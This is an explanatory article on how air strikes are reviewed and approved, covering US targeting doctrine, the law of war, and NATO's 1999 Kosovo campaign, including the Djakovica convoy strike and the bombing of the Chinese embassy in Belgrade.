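# Who approves air strikes, and how fast: Kosovo, Iraq, the war against ISIS, and AI-assisted targeting

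## How an air strike is chosen, reviewed and approved

An air strike is an attack by an aircraft, drone or missile on a person, vehicle, building or piece of ground. Armed forces call the work before a strike targeting. Staff choose what to hit, check that they may lawfully hit it and match a weapon to it, and then someone with the authority to do so approves or rejects the strike. That person may be a president or a colonel, and may have a week or ten minutes to decide. Who approved strikes, and how fast, differed a good deal between the air campaigns over Kosovo in 1999, Iraq in 2003, the territory of the Islamic State group (ISIS), Gaza and, in 2026, Iran. Software now does part of the preparation, although the checks are older than the software. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff find, rank and assign targets.

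The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives a full public description of US procedure, which American commanders follow in all but exceptional circumstances. It describes a six-phase cycle in which a commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, specialists work out what each weapon would do to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) suggests that officers were still learning the same six phases in August 2026. The ten-day course spends one hour on the law of war and another on collateral damage estimation. Doctrine describes only how targeting should work. The orders for a particular war, which contain the numbers, are usually secret, and the services' detailed manual for fast strikes, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics,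 Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

There are two routes to a strike. Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff have researched, reviewed and scheduled in advance, usually over days or longer. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for the schedule and get minutes or hours of review. It is a mistake, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, to equate deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones, because the difference lies in the time available. (Accounts of older wars use other words: American doctrine spoke of "planned" and "immediate" targeting until a revision of the January 2002 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*.)

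A strike on a building can therefore follow either route. In an invented example, enemy fighters assemble rockets on the ground floor of a two-storey print works on the edge of a town. Families live in the flats next door, and there is a clinic across the road.

### The deliberate route

An analyst trying to find out where the rockets come from notices lorries at the print works and nominates the building as a target. Colleagues open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for imagery, intelligence, planning notes and legal notes. They fill it over the following days, trying to establish what happens in the building and at what hours, which part of it matters, and how quickly the enemy could move the work somewhere else.

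The commander can also ask intelligence agencies outside the command to check the analysts' account of the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this vetting and make it optional. They advise against vetting every target, because the agencies lack the staff, and recommend it only for targets that analysts could easily misidentify or that have both civilian and military uses. A print works that still prints the local newspaper would be a good candidate.

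The next step is the no-strike list, a database of places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The clinic is on it. Some places are listed because the law protects them, others because hitting them would damage relations with a government or a population. Because an entry may reflect policy, attacking a listed place is not always illegal, as Germany insisted in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). The law also protects a clinic that nobody has entered in the database, and such omissions matter more for accidents. If the print works were on the list, say as a former school, staff would have to ask for its removal before anyone could authorise a strike.

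A board next validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when force may be used and who must approve it. If the print works passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Weapons specialists choose an aimpoint and a bomb and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to nearby people and buildings. A legal adviser reviews their choices and the estimate.

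Planners usually have more targets than aircraft. They rank the targets, draw a line where the aircraft are likely to run out, and take the draft list to the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in the operation. The commander can approve, reject or change it. Under the doctrine, the commander normally gets a briefing that summarises the plan, rather than reading the folder on each target. So even on the slow route, the final approval may cover a whole list, and people of lower rank have to do much of the careful checking beforehand.

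The print works then appears in a tasking order, a squadron plans the mission, and a crew flies it. Checks continue until the crew drops the bomb. If the fighters moved out on Tuesday and the strike is due on Thursday, the building may no longer be a lawful target, and someone has to notice and cancel the strike.

### The same building within the hour

Now suppose that nobody has heard of the print works. At two in the afternoon, a drone crew following a lorry sees men carry rockets into the building. The rockets will probably be gone by dusk.

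American forces handle this in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The crew has completed the first step by finding something. To fix it, staff turn other sensors on the building, establish its exact position and reach positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that it is a lawful military target. They also estimate how long the rockets will stay. Somebody then tracks the target until the strike is over. Nearly all the remaining work falls into the fourth step, "target". In a strike cell, a command post where staff receive strike requests and direct aircraft, they validate the building, check it against the no-strike and restricted lists, estimate the collateral damage, pick a weapon, clear the airspace and get a decision. At ten to three an aircraft engages, and the crew assesses the damage from the video. The clock times are invented, but the order follows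 the doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow staff to run several of the steps at once.

| Check | Deliberate route | Dynamic route |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A folder that analysts fill over days | Live video and whatever the databases already hold |
| Outside vetting | Available if the commander wants it | Rarely any time for it |
| Validation | A board | The staff of the strike cell, during the "target" step |
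| No-strike list | Several chances to spot a problem | A quick look-up |
| Collateral damage estimate | Several weapons and hours compared | An estimate for the weapons within reach |
| Legal advice | Time with the folder | Time with the screen |
| Approval | A commander approves a list | One officer approves one strike |

Dynamic targeting formally keeps every legal requirement. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards to both routes, but acknowledge that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail. Their definition of a finished target allows for this, because it requires only enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Each check on a dynamic target therefore rests on less evidence, and fewer people examine that evidence with fresh eyes. If the drone crew has mistaken lengths of drainpipe for rockets, an analyst with a week might discover the error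 from other sources, but the people in the strike cell are mostly looking at the same video as the crew. The Joint Chiefs expect coordination and approval to be even shorter when a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

Forces can also strike quickly without cutting steps from the review, if they do much of it beforehand. A time-sensitive target is one so valuable or dangerous, and available so briefly, that forces strike it ahead of others. Only the joint force commander may give a target that status, and the Joint Chiefs want staff to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance. A crew may destroy a missile launcher eight minutes after finding it, but weeks of review may have come before the strike. Staff can decide in advance that launchers of a certain type are worth striking, but they can't know who will be standing next to one when a crew finds it.

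### Who may approve

Target engagement authority is the power to approve a particular strike, and the term also refers to the officer who holds it. This power starts with the joint force commander, who issues guidance on which decisions subordinates may make. It can pass down to the commander of the air or land forces and then to an officer in a strike cell, or up to the defense secretary or the president.

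Rules of engagement determine much of this sorting. They must comply with the law of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) stresses, but are often stricter. They commonly include a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher rank. For example, a colonel in the strike cell might be allowed to approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths, a general those with up to five, and only Washington those with more. At night, with the clinic shut and a small bomb, the estimate for the print works is zero, so the colonel decides. At noon, with a queue at the clinic door, the estimate is seven, so the request goes to Washington.

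Staff who want a quick decision therefore have a reason to wait for dark or use a smaller bomb, which makes the strike safer for people nearby. They also have a reason to produce a low estimate of civilian harm, which may not make the strike any safer.

In US practice, the highest level of review is for sensitive targets, which must go to the defense secretary or the president because of the likely civilian harm, diplomatic fallout or environmental hazard. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive, meaning that it needs this review but can't wait. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the collateral damage estimate is higher than the rules allow.

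Delegation saves time because fewer headquarters have to receive the request, understand it and call back. The Joint Chiefs favour giving authority over time-sensitive targets to whichever command post has the best picture of events and a direct line to the crew. Delegation also allows more decisions to be made at once. If a decision takes twenty minutes, one general can make three an hour, and six colonels can make eighteen. In a campaign that needs many more strikes, the shortage of generals to approve them will become a limit long before the shortage of aircraft does. However, a colonel usually has a smaller staff than a general and a narrower view of the war, and six colonels will differ on how much civilian harm is too much.

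Whoever holds the authority to approve a strike has a legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US military, who advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The adviser neither approves the strike nor can veto it, and the commander remains responsible even if the adviser agrees. This is partly because how much it matters to destroy this rocket workshop today is a military judgement. The lawyer can test the reasoning, ask what the estimate assumes and point out relevant facts, such as that the clinic shuts at six.

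Joint Chiefs doctrine says a lawyer should be "immediately available" and consulted at every level of command. It doesn't specify how long the lawyer should have to review the evidence, and it can't guarantee that the lawyer will feel free to object. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group and a severe critic of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, argues that he undermined legal oversight when he removed senior military lawyers and replaced the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It is hard to tell from outside how this affected any given strike. The loss of specialists in civilian harm is better documented. DoW Inspector General (2026), a report by the internal watchdog of the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), found that the department's components had lost or reassigned many of these specialists and stopped paying for their data platform. The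 department may therefore not be complying with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have.

### What the law demands of each attack

The same legal tests apply on both routes. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The first rule is distinction. Under Articles 51 and 52, forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The print works qualifies because of how it is used, and only while that use continues.

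An attack on a valid military objective must still be proportionate. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. Article 57 also requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive, and give warning where circumstances permit.

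None of these articles sets a casualty number, so a casualty threshold determines who decides on a strike, not whether it is lawful. If the rockets in the print works are rusted scrap, two expected deaths next door may well be excessive, even if the colonel has authority to approve the strike. A strike above the threshold can also be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using casualty estimates alone to decide whether to strike or whether to refer the decision up the chain of command.

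The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it is bound by customary law but not by the treaty. The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) holds that customary law contains parallel rules on conducting hostilities. American doctrine defines a military objective in almost the same words as the treaty, but the United States interprets the definition more broadly, to cover things that sustain an enemy's war effort as well as things used in the fighting. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the treaty does not state this explicitly.

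Another disagreement that bears on hurried decisions is over what an officer should do when unsure whether a person or object is civilian. The Protocol says to presume that it is. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 quoted that rule but denied that it was part of customary law, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. The Pentagon feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Critics thought it had misread customary law. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the Manual to include a legal duty to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates a military objective. It also added a subsection on precautions to verify targets, which the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes. Lawfire's *DoD's law of war about-face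 is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) defends the old position, arguing that the presumption will put more civilians at risk. The worry about human shields is serious, but the presumption affects the building where the drone crew has seen only men and boxes, not the rocket workshop, where the crew has seen the rockets go in.

The Department of Defense also reassured commanders that the law still lets them act "at the speed of relevance", on a good-faith assessment of the information they have, because the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. Queguiner notes the same limit in a review of Article 57. States generally take feasible to mean practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones, so the amount of checking the law requires depends partly on the time available. An officer who strikes without a second night of surveillance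 has not broken the rule if the rockets will leave at dusk, but may well owe the people next door that second night if the rockets will be there all month.

This works well enough when the enemy's actions limit the time available. But suppose the print works will stand there all month, and the officer has twenty minutes to review it because headquarters wants two hundred targets a day. The better argument seems to be that a longer review is feasible, because the commander chose the tempo (the number of targets struck in a given time) and striking fewer buildings would leave more time for each. The opposing argument is that staff are finite and that military considerations count. The text of Article 57 doesn't settle the question.

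## Kosovo 1999: approval by allied governments and the demand for more targets

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop the government of Slobodan Milosevic from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Allied leaders expected two or three nights of air strikes, but the bombing lasted 78 days. General Wesley Clark of the US Army was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and Lieutenant General Michael Short of the US Air Force ran the air operation from Vicenza, Italy. Short had much less say over targets than an air commander would expect. Politicians decided whether to strike fixed targets, such as bridges and barracks.

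### From nomination to the air commander

*NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, describes how a fixed target such as a fuel depot was approved and scheduled. The process usually began with American analysts at an air base in England, who gathered satellite and drone pictures. Planners at Clark's NATO headquarters in Belgium and his American headquarters in Germany (he held both commands) then built the target's folder, judged its military value and estimated the danger to civilians. Lawyers checked it against the law of war. It then went to a coordination board, to Admiral James Ellis, who commanded the US task force from Naples, and finally to Clark, who reviewed every target himself. Political leaders also had to agree. Staff in Germany or on a US flagship then chose aimpoints and weapons, and Short put the target on the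 day's schedule.

Air Force Magazine's *Wesley Clark's War* (2001), a hostile review of Clark's memoirs, says this took two weeks. The magazine gives no source for the figure and belongs to an association that champions the Air Force, but Lambeth also found the process exceptionally slow. NATO had planned for such a short war that it had no smoothly running system for reviewing targets until late April.

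Accounts differ on which governments could object. Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, names Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin as the capitals that approved individual fixed targets. Lambeth gives a shorter list. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, adds that commanders gained some authority over fixed targets as the war went on. On Lambeth's and GAO's accounts, the arrangement was roughly this:

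| Decision | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| A new phase of bombing or a new category of target | All 19 allies |
| A fixed target of high political significance, or one with a significant risk to civilians | The United States, Britain and France |
| A fixed target in Montenegro | France insisted on a review |
| Other fixed targets | At first political leaders and the high command; by the end military commanders, if the target was military and the expected civilian harm low |
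| Serbian forces in the field in Kosovo | Short, without asking any government |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up two powers. A government could forbid a target to everyone, or merely refuse to let its own pilots attack it. Every day Short sent out the schedule and waited while the allies' officers asked their capitals whether they accepted their targets. If a refusal came early, he could give the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law. If it came late he cancelled the strike, and in Air Force Magazine's *Washington Watch* (1999) he describes recalling aircraft that had already taken off. France went further and vetoed some targets for the whole alliance. Britain had a say over American aircraft that flew from British bases. (Short has parliament approving their targets, but he presumably means the government.)

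Even Lambeth's account is not quite consistent. He says only three countries reviewed individual targets, yet he also reports that the Dutch government refused to approve an attack on Milosevic's presidential palace because there was a Rembrandt inside.

US European Command, rather than NATO, assigned targets for the B-2 bomber, the F-117 stealth fighter and cruise missiles, using its own planning team in Vicenza and its own daily orders. The Pentagon wanted this separate chain to protect secrets and prevent leaks. Allies had no right to review these targets unless they were politically significant or striking them posed a significant risk to civilians. Allied controllers sometimes saw American aircraft on their radar screens where they expected none. One of the B-2s bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May.

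### Fifty-one targets, then two thousand

Clark opened the war with 51 approved targets, most of them air defences. According to Air Force Magazine, planners had briefed him on at least 120, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed him to submit more. After a week he had only about 100.

Clark also wanted to bomb Serbia every night, and the target list was too short for that. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of the strikes were on fixed targets that NATO had already hit. Some of these repeat strikes made sense, because the Serbs made repairs quickly and large sites had many aimpoints, but crews called the others "bouncing rubble".

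The allies gradually loosened their control, giving Clark blanket approval for broad classes of target, including air defences, command posts and supplies. At a summit in Washington in late April, they resolved to escalate. NATO's master file of targets grew from 169 on the eve of the war to more than 976 by early June. Lambeth warns that the file listed candidates rather than approved targets, and that getting each one approved remained difficult to the end.

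After receiving the blanket approval, Clark told his staff to find 5,000 candidate targets. They convinced him that Serbia did not contain that many, so he settled on 2,000, which some planners mocked as "T2K". The story is well supported by Elaine Grossman's April 2000 reporting for the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, which Lambeth draws on, and by Clark's memoirs, in which he defended the number. He explained that a large, round number would get NATO past the daily struggle over how many targets governments had approved. That aim made some sense, since he kept running out of approved targets.

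The effect on research is harder to establish. Lambeth concludes that staff began to nominate targets with no connection to Yugoslavia's military capability, and that some aimpoints had little to recommend them except a safe distance from people's homes. His evidence is mainly the complaints of planners and the judgement of William Arkin, a military analyst who thought the targets were selected meticulously but mostly without military justification. Short, who disliked many of the targets, insists that military lawyers reviewed every one. Both accounts may be right, because a lawyer can find that a factory qualifies as a military objective even if no one has worked out what destroying it would achieve.

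A numerical goal could easily have this result, because staff who must fill a list will look for targets that governments will approve quickly, and those tend to be far from civilians. Each such strike is safer for people on the ground than one in the middle of a city. But under the proportionality rule, a target with almost no military value can't justify even a small risk to civilians nearby. GAO also found that because governments approved targets one at a time, planners could not easily attack a whole system, such as fuel supply, in a way that would have a measurable effect.

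The rush for targets did lead to better estimates of civilian harm. Planners began to sort candidate targets into four levels according to the likely harm to civilians, and analysts could predict how far broken glass would fly and at what distance it would still pierce skin. Using these forecasts to choose the weapon, aimpoint and angle of impact made individual strikes safer. It also made more strikes possible, because it often persuaded political leaders to approve targets in central Belgrade.

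### Short's complaint and the case for political control

Short thought NATO had won by luck. He would have asked political leaders to approve whole sets of targets, such as power grids and command posts, let them remove any they disliked, and then attacked the rest as he saw fit. He thought politicians weren't trained to choose targets and picked ones that put no pressure on Milosevic. He told Air Force Magazine that under his approach, Belgrade's leaders would have woken after the first night to a smoking city without electricity. Many of the Americans GAO consulted also believed that following US doctrine would have shortened the war, reduced the damage to Yugoslavia and put aircrews at less risk.

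Nobody can test that claim, but Short's alternative shows fairly clearly what the politicians were holding back. He wanted heavy early attacks on things that civilians relied on, and he saw it as a benefit that these would turn people against Milosevic. Jacques Chirac, the French president, objected to high-explosive attacks that would disable Belgrade's electricity grid for a long time. American planners found a weapon he would accept, which scatters carbon-graphite threads over power lines and shorts them out. On 3 May it cut off electricity to 70 percent of the country, and workers had the equipment running again within 15 hours. Short's account of the last weeks, when Belgrade went without power for days, suggests that this restraint did not last.

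Some of the restrictions put crews at greater risk. Short recalls an attack on a bridge near the city of Nis on a market day, with about twenty civilians on or near it. NATO's leaders then told him to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. An airman who flew in the campaign, writing for the Hoover Institution, traces the order instead to a strike on 12 April that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. Short protested that the Serbs would soon know when to expect his pilots. His worry was reasonable, but far fewer people cross a bridge at those hours than on a market day, and NATO flew more than 38,000 sorties without losing a pilot.

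The same airman doubts that politicians ever just set the aims and left the rest to generals. Short admired the 1991 Gulf War for roughly that arrangement, but two days before the bombing of Iraq began, the secretaries of state and defense went through the target list. After American aircraft hit a bunker in Baghdad and killed an estimated 204 civilians sheltering there, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed every sortie proposed against the city. Five targets there were struck in the last two weeks of the war, down from 25 in the two weeks before. The airman argues that leaders are bound to look at strikes now that every bomb is recorded on video.

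GAO treats the limits mainly as something NATO had to accept to keep 19 governments together. Some governments feared a public backlash or the cost of rebuilding what NATO destroyed. One was a coalition that included a party that wanted the bombing to stop. NATO also needed its members' airfields and airspace, so a bolder campaign might have been less effective if it had driven out a country such as Italy. Short maintained that the only American national interest in the war was NATO's survival. If he was right, the United States seems to have had little reason to risk the alliance for a better target list.

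### Searching for forces in Kosovo

Clark cared most about hitting Serbian troops and tanks in Kosovo. Short considered this a waste of effort, although these were the targets he could approve himself. On 12 April NATO aircraft began attacking them in what airmen called "flex" targeting, an early form of dynamic targeting. Some crews waited on the ground or near a tanker until somebody reported a target, and controllers occasionally diverted others from planned missions. A third group circled over Kosovo, where a pilot acting as forward air controller searched an assigned area. When he found something, he tried to identify it, judged the danger to civilians and sought permission from a command aircraft or Vicenza to attack. He then dropped his own bombs and directed other pilots to nearby targets.

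For most of the war, about half of Short's available ground-attack sorties were flown over Kosovo, but NATO was improvising the targeting. During the first half of the war, the officers who chose flex targets had no guidance about priorities and ordered strikes on whatever looked militarily significant. Vicenza had no separate cell for this work until late April.

### The Djakovica convoy

On 14 April, two days after the search began, American F-16s attacked vehicles on a road near Djakovica in south-western Kosovo. In Lambeth's reconstruction, the leader of the F-16s, who was also the forward air controller, saw a convoy of evenly spaced vehicles, uniform in size and colour. The people in it seemed to be burning houses one after another. He and the crew of the command aircraft discussed at length the need to avoid harming refugees. With a drone also observing the convoy, the crew confirmed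 that it was a valid military target and sent in every fighter available nearby.

The fighters dropped 500-pound laser-guided bombs. During the attack, someone reported that some of the vehicles might be civilian tractors, and the controller called the fighters off. The command aircraft asked for a new identification, so slower OA-10 aircraft, whose pilots had powerful stabilised binoculars, came to look. One pilot saw military vehicles, but also multicoloured ones that might be civilian, and the controller ended the attack.

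Human Rights Watch later counted 73 civilians dead, while Serbian news reports gave 80. NATO conceded only that it "may have" hit civilian vehicles, and the American wing commander, Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, thought nobody would ever establish all the details. Short watched the cockpit tape five times before he could see that the vehicles were tractors pulling wagons. He called the strike a mistake rather than a war crime, and said the pilot had been flying at 450 miles an hour in bad weather, under fire, with one chance to identify what he saw.

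"One chance" does not fit well with Lambeth's account of a long radio discussion and attacks by several aircraft. The controller had asked for a second opinion and got one, but the officers who confirmed the identification were also watching from the air. Lambeth thought the identification complied with the rules of engagement, but the vehicles' even spacing and matching colours were poor evidence that nobody in the convoy was a refugee. A look through binoculars finally raised enough doubt to end the attack, after the bombs had fallen. The OA-10s were close by, so the controller might have called them first, though he had a reason to hurry if he believed he was watching soldiers burn down houses.

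NATO then tightened the procedure. Pilots needed clearance from Vicenza unless a target was plainly military, such as a tank in the open. Short often made the decision himself after checking another source, such as drone video. He also relaxed the rule that kept aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of range of guns and shoulder-launched missiles, so that controllers could descend and use binoculars. Lambeth puts the new limits at 5,000 feet for controllers and 8,000 for some bombing. He doubts that routine low flying would have prevented many mistakes, because a fast jet near the ground passes over a vehicle in moments and cannot bomb precisely.

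NATO therefore responded to a quick strike that went wrong by sending decisions higher up the chain of command and taking longer over them. Aircraft ran low on fuel while they waited and had to leave. Lambeth thinks the new rules restricted flex targeting more than the altitude limit did. He also considers the search for Serbian forces a failure overall, and mainly blames bad weather, good hiding places and the lack of a NATO ground threat.

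### The count of the dead and the tribunal's review

Human Rights Watch counted between 489 and 528 civilian deaths in 90 incidents over the whole campaign. Lambeth puts the total at no more than 500, which he considers astonishingly low for some 28,000 bombs and missiles. Slow approval did not guarantee civilians' safety. By Lambeth's account, most of the incidents that killed civilians were strikes on buildings that planners had chosen in advance, although attacks on refugees whom crews mistook for soldiers were among the deadliest.

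The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had jurisdiction over NATO's conduct as well as Serbia's. Its prosecutor set up a committee to review the bombing, and in June 2000 the committee advised against investigating either the campaign as a whole or any single incident. It did not think that about 500 deaths in more than 10,000 strike sorties suggested NATO had set out to harm civilians. It saw nothing unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences. On Djakovica, it thought an earlier look from a lower altitude would have helped, but that neither the crews nor their commanders had been reckless enough to justify criminal charges. More generally, it concluded that either the law was too unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence.

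Amnesty International wanted the tribunal to investigate. Several international lawyers found the committee's reasoning weak, because judges exist partly to settle unclear law and prosecutors open investigations to find evidence. The committee had worked mainly from public documents and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. It interviewed nobody who had directed or flown the missions, and when the prosecutor's office asked NATO about particular incidents, NATO gave general answers.

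The objection about evidence seems the stronger one, since NATO held most of the records that could have shown whether an officer had been reckless. The committee was also asking whether individuals had committed crimes, which is a narrower question than whether NATO had taken all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of war crimes but concluded that NATO had violated the law of war.

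## The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought arms for the Yugoslav military. The bombs killed three people. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* names them as the journalists Shao Yunhuan and Xu Xinghu, and Xu's wife, Zhu Ying. China counted 21 wounded and the United States counted 20.

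This was deliberate targeting. Staff had weeks to check the building, unlike the pilots over Djakovica, who had to identify targets from moving aircraft. Nearly all the public information about how the error happened comes from three American officials. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, gave the State Department's explanation to the Chinese government in June. In July, the director of the CIA (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*) and the deputy secretary of defense (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*) testified to the House intelligence committee.

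### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA began to consider the directorate as a target in March. It had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or had the embassy in the right place. The embassy had moved from old Belgrade in 1996, but the 1997 map still had it at the old site, with an unlabelled building at the new one.

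The officer then used "intersection" and "resection", techniques that soldiers learn for estimating the position of something distant or out of reach. According to Pickering, the officer marked three places with known addresses on the map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these places across the Bulevar and assumed that the house numbers at the crossings would match those of the known addresses. That would be true only if parallel streets used the same sequence of numbers, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of those assumptions were wrong, and the method led the officer to a building on a side street, about 300 metres from the directorate.

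An error of 300 metres is acceptable when a soldier only needs to know roughly where a hill is, but in a city it can put bombs on the wrong building.

### Why the checks passed

CIA officials reviewed the nomination at three meetings. According to Tenet, nobody explained how the officer had found the building, and nobody asked. The package the agency sent out gave the location without a warning that it was an estimate, so reviewers elsewhere assumed it was accurate. The CIA had no written procedure for preparing nominations. It usually advised the military on which kinds of target mattered most, and had never before assembled a complete nomination, with coordinates, on its own. Tenet admitted that he would also have approved the package if it had come to him.

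The agency sent the package to the Pentagon and to its representative at US European Command at the same time. Hamre explained that other intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before anyone submitted it for approval. They didn't evaluate this one. When the package came back to the Pentagon from Europe, it looked complete, and the staff took it at face value.

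Reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against a database entry made by an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. The two matched because both rested on the CIA officer's mistake. Checking data against its own source in this way is called circular validation. The reviewers had established only that nobody had mistyped a digit, not who occupied the building.

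The no-strike list should have been an independent safeguard. However, every American database that included the embassy still had it at its old site, some four miles away. The compilers had not built the target database and the no-strike list independently, so Pickering thought the old address had simply passed from one to the other. He also acknowledged that the new address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. American officials had visited the embassy there, and an intelligence report from 1997 gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it. Staff gave priority to recording things that could endanger American forces, and an embassy could not. (The age of target data became an issue again in 2026, after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.)

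Analysts also studied satellite pictures of the building and saw no flag or seal. An intelligence official in the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) said it looked like the headquarters they expected, a five- or six-storey building with something like a warehouse beside it. The wall around it proved little, since many military sites in Yugoslavia had fences.

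The staff who estimated collateral damage noticed a sports facility nearby, and this was one reason for attacking at midnight, when it would be empty. An office block would probably have been almost empty at that hour too, but about fifty people were reportedly in the embassy.

Final approval also came from a very high level. President Clinton was among those who reviewed the document depicting the target, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers. Hamre said that senior officials normally ask at this stage whether the target is legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and how to limit the harm to others. They asked these questions about the directorate and got reasonable answers. They did not normally question a target's location, because they assumed that somebody below them had settled it. Sending the decision to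 a more senior person therefore did not protect against this kind of mistake.

It is unclear whether the allies had a real chance to spot the mistake. The B-2's targets went through the separate American chain of command, although one official at the Pentagon briefing understood that the process had included consultations with NATO. Two NATO countries still had working embassies in Belgrade, and their diplomats could presumably have said where the Chinese embassy was.

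### The officer who telephoned

One CIA officer did suspect a mistake. His job had nothing to do with targeting, and he heard about the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away from the chosen building. Tenet told the committee that on Tuesday 4 May the CIA officer telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the American task force in Naples, explained the discrepancy and said he was trying to resolve it. The CIA officer didn't know that the directorate was already on the list of targets to strike.

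That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion. He left for a training course on 6 and 7 May without passing it on, an omission Tenet attributed only to "a variety of circumstances". When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, so he told another officer in Naples of his concern. By then the bomber was on its way. The bombs fell at about 5:45 p.m. Washington time, at most a few hours after he returned.

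Accounts differ on what the officer said in that last call. The officers in Europe thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Neither he nor they took the matter to anyone senior. Hamre told the committee that this was because neither side thought the strike needed stopping. That is a little hard to reconcile with the officer's decision to spend the afternoon trying to reach Naples after he came back from a course. But he did not suspect that the building was an embassy, and a warning that it might be the wrong office was much weaker than a warning that it might be an embassy.

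The headquarters had the power to stop the strike. Hamre said that commanders had deliberately given officers further down the chain authority to halt attacks, though not to start them, and that officers had used that authority several times during the war. But the person with the relevant knowledge had no place in the process and no obvious person to call. Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the calls had little to do with the underlying fault. He argued that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, it would not have shown that the system worked.

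### Was it deliberate?

The Chinese government told Pickering that it found his explanation unconvincing and did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. It had already suspended high-level military exchanges and human rights talks with the United States. It demanded a thorough investigation and severe punishment for those responsible.

China had further grounds for suspicion because of what the bombs had hit. Schmitt (1999), in *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*, cites American officials and a Western diplomat who said the attack had destroyed the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre and that two of the dead were intelligence officers rather than journalists.

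In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer*, working with the Danish paper *Politiken*, reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose. *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999) said that NATO had detected the embassy relaying signals for the Yugoslav army, and that somebody had then taken it off the list of prohibited targets. The reporters cited senior military and intelligence sources in Europe and the United States, as well as three NATO officers: a flight controller in Naples, an intelligence officer who monitored Yugoslav radio from Macedonia, and a senior officer at headquarters in Brussels. The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO* quotes the officer in Macedonia as saying that army signals disappeared for 24 hours after NATO bombed Milosevic's residence on 23 April. FAIR, a US press-monitoring group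 that had urged US newspapers to pursue the story, says that the sources included a four-star NATO general.

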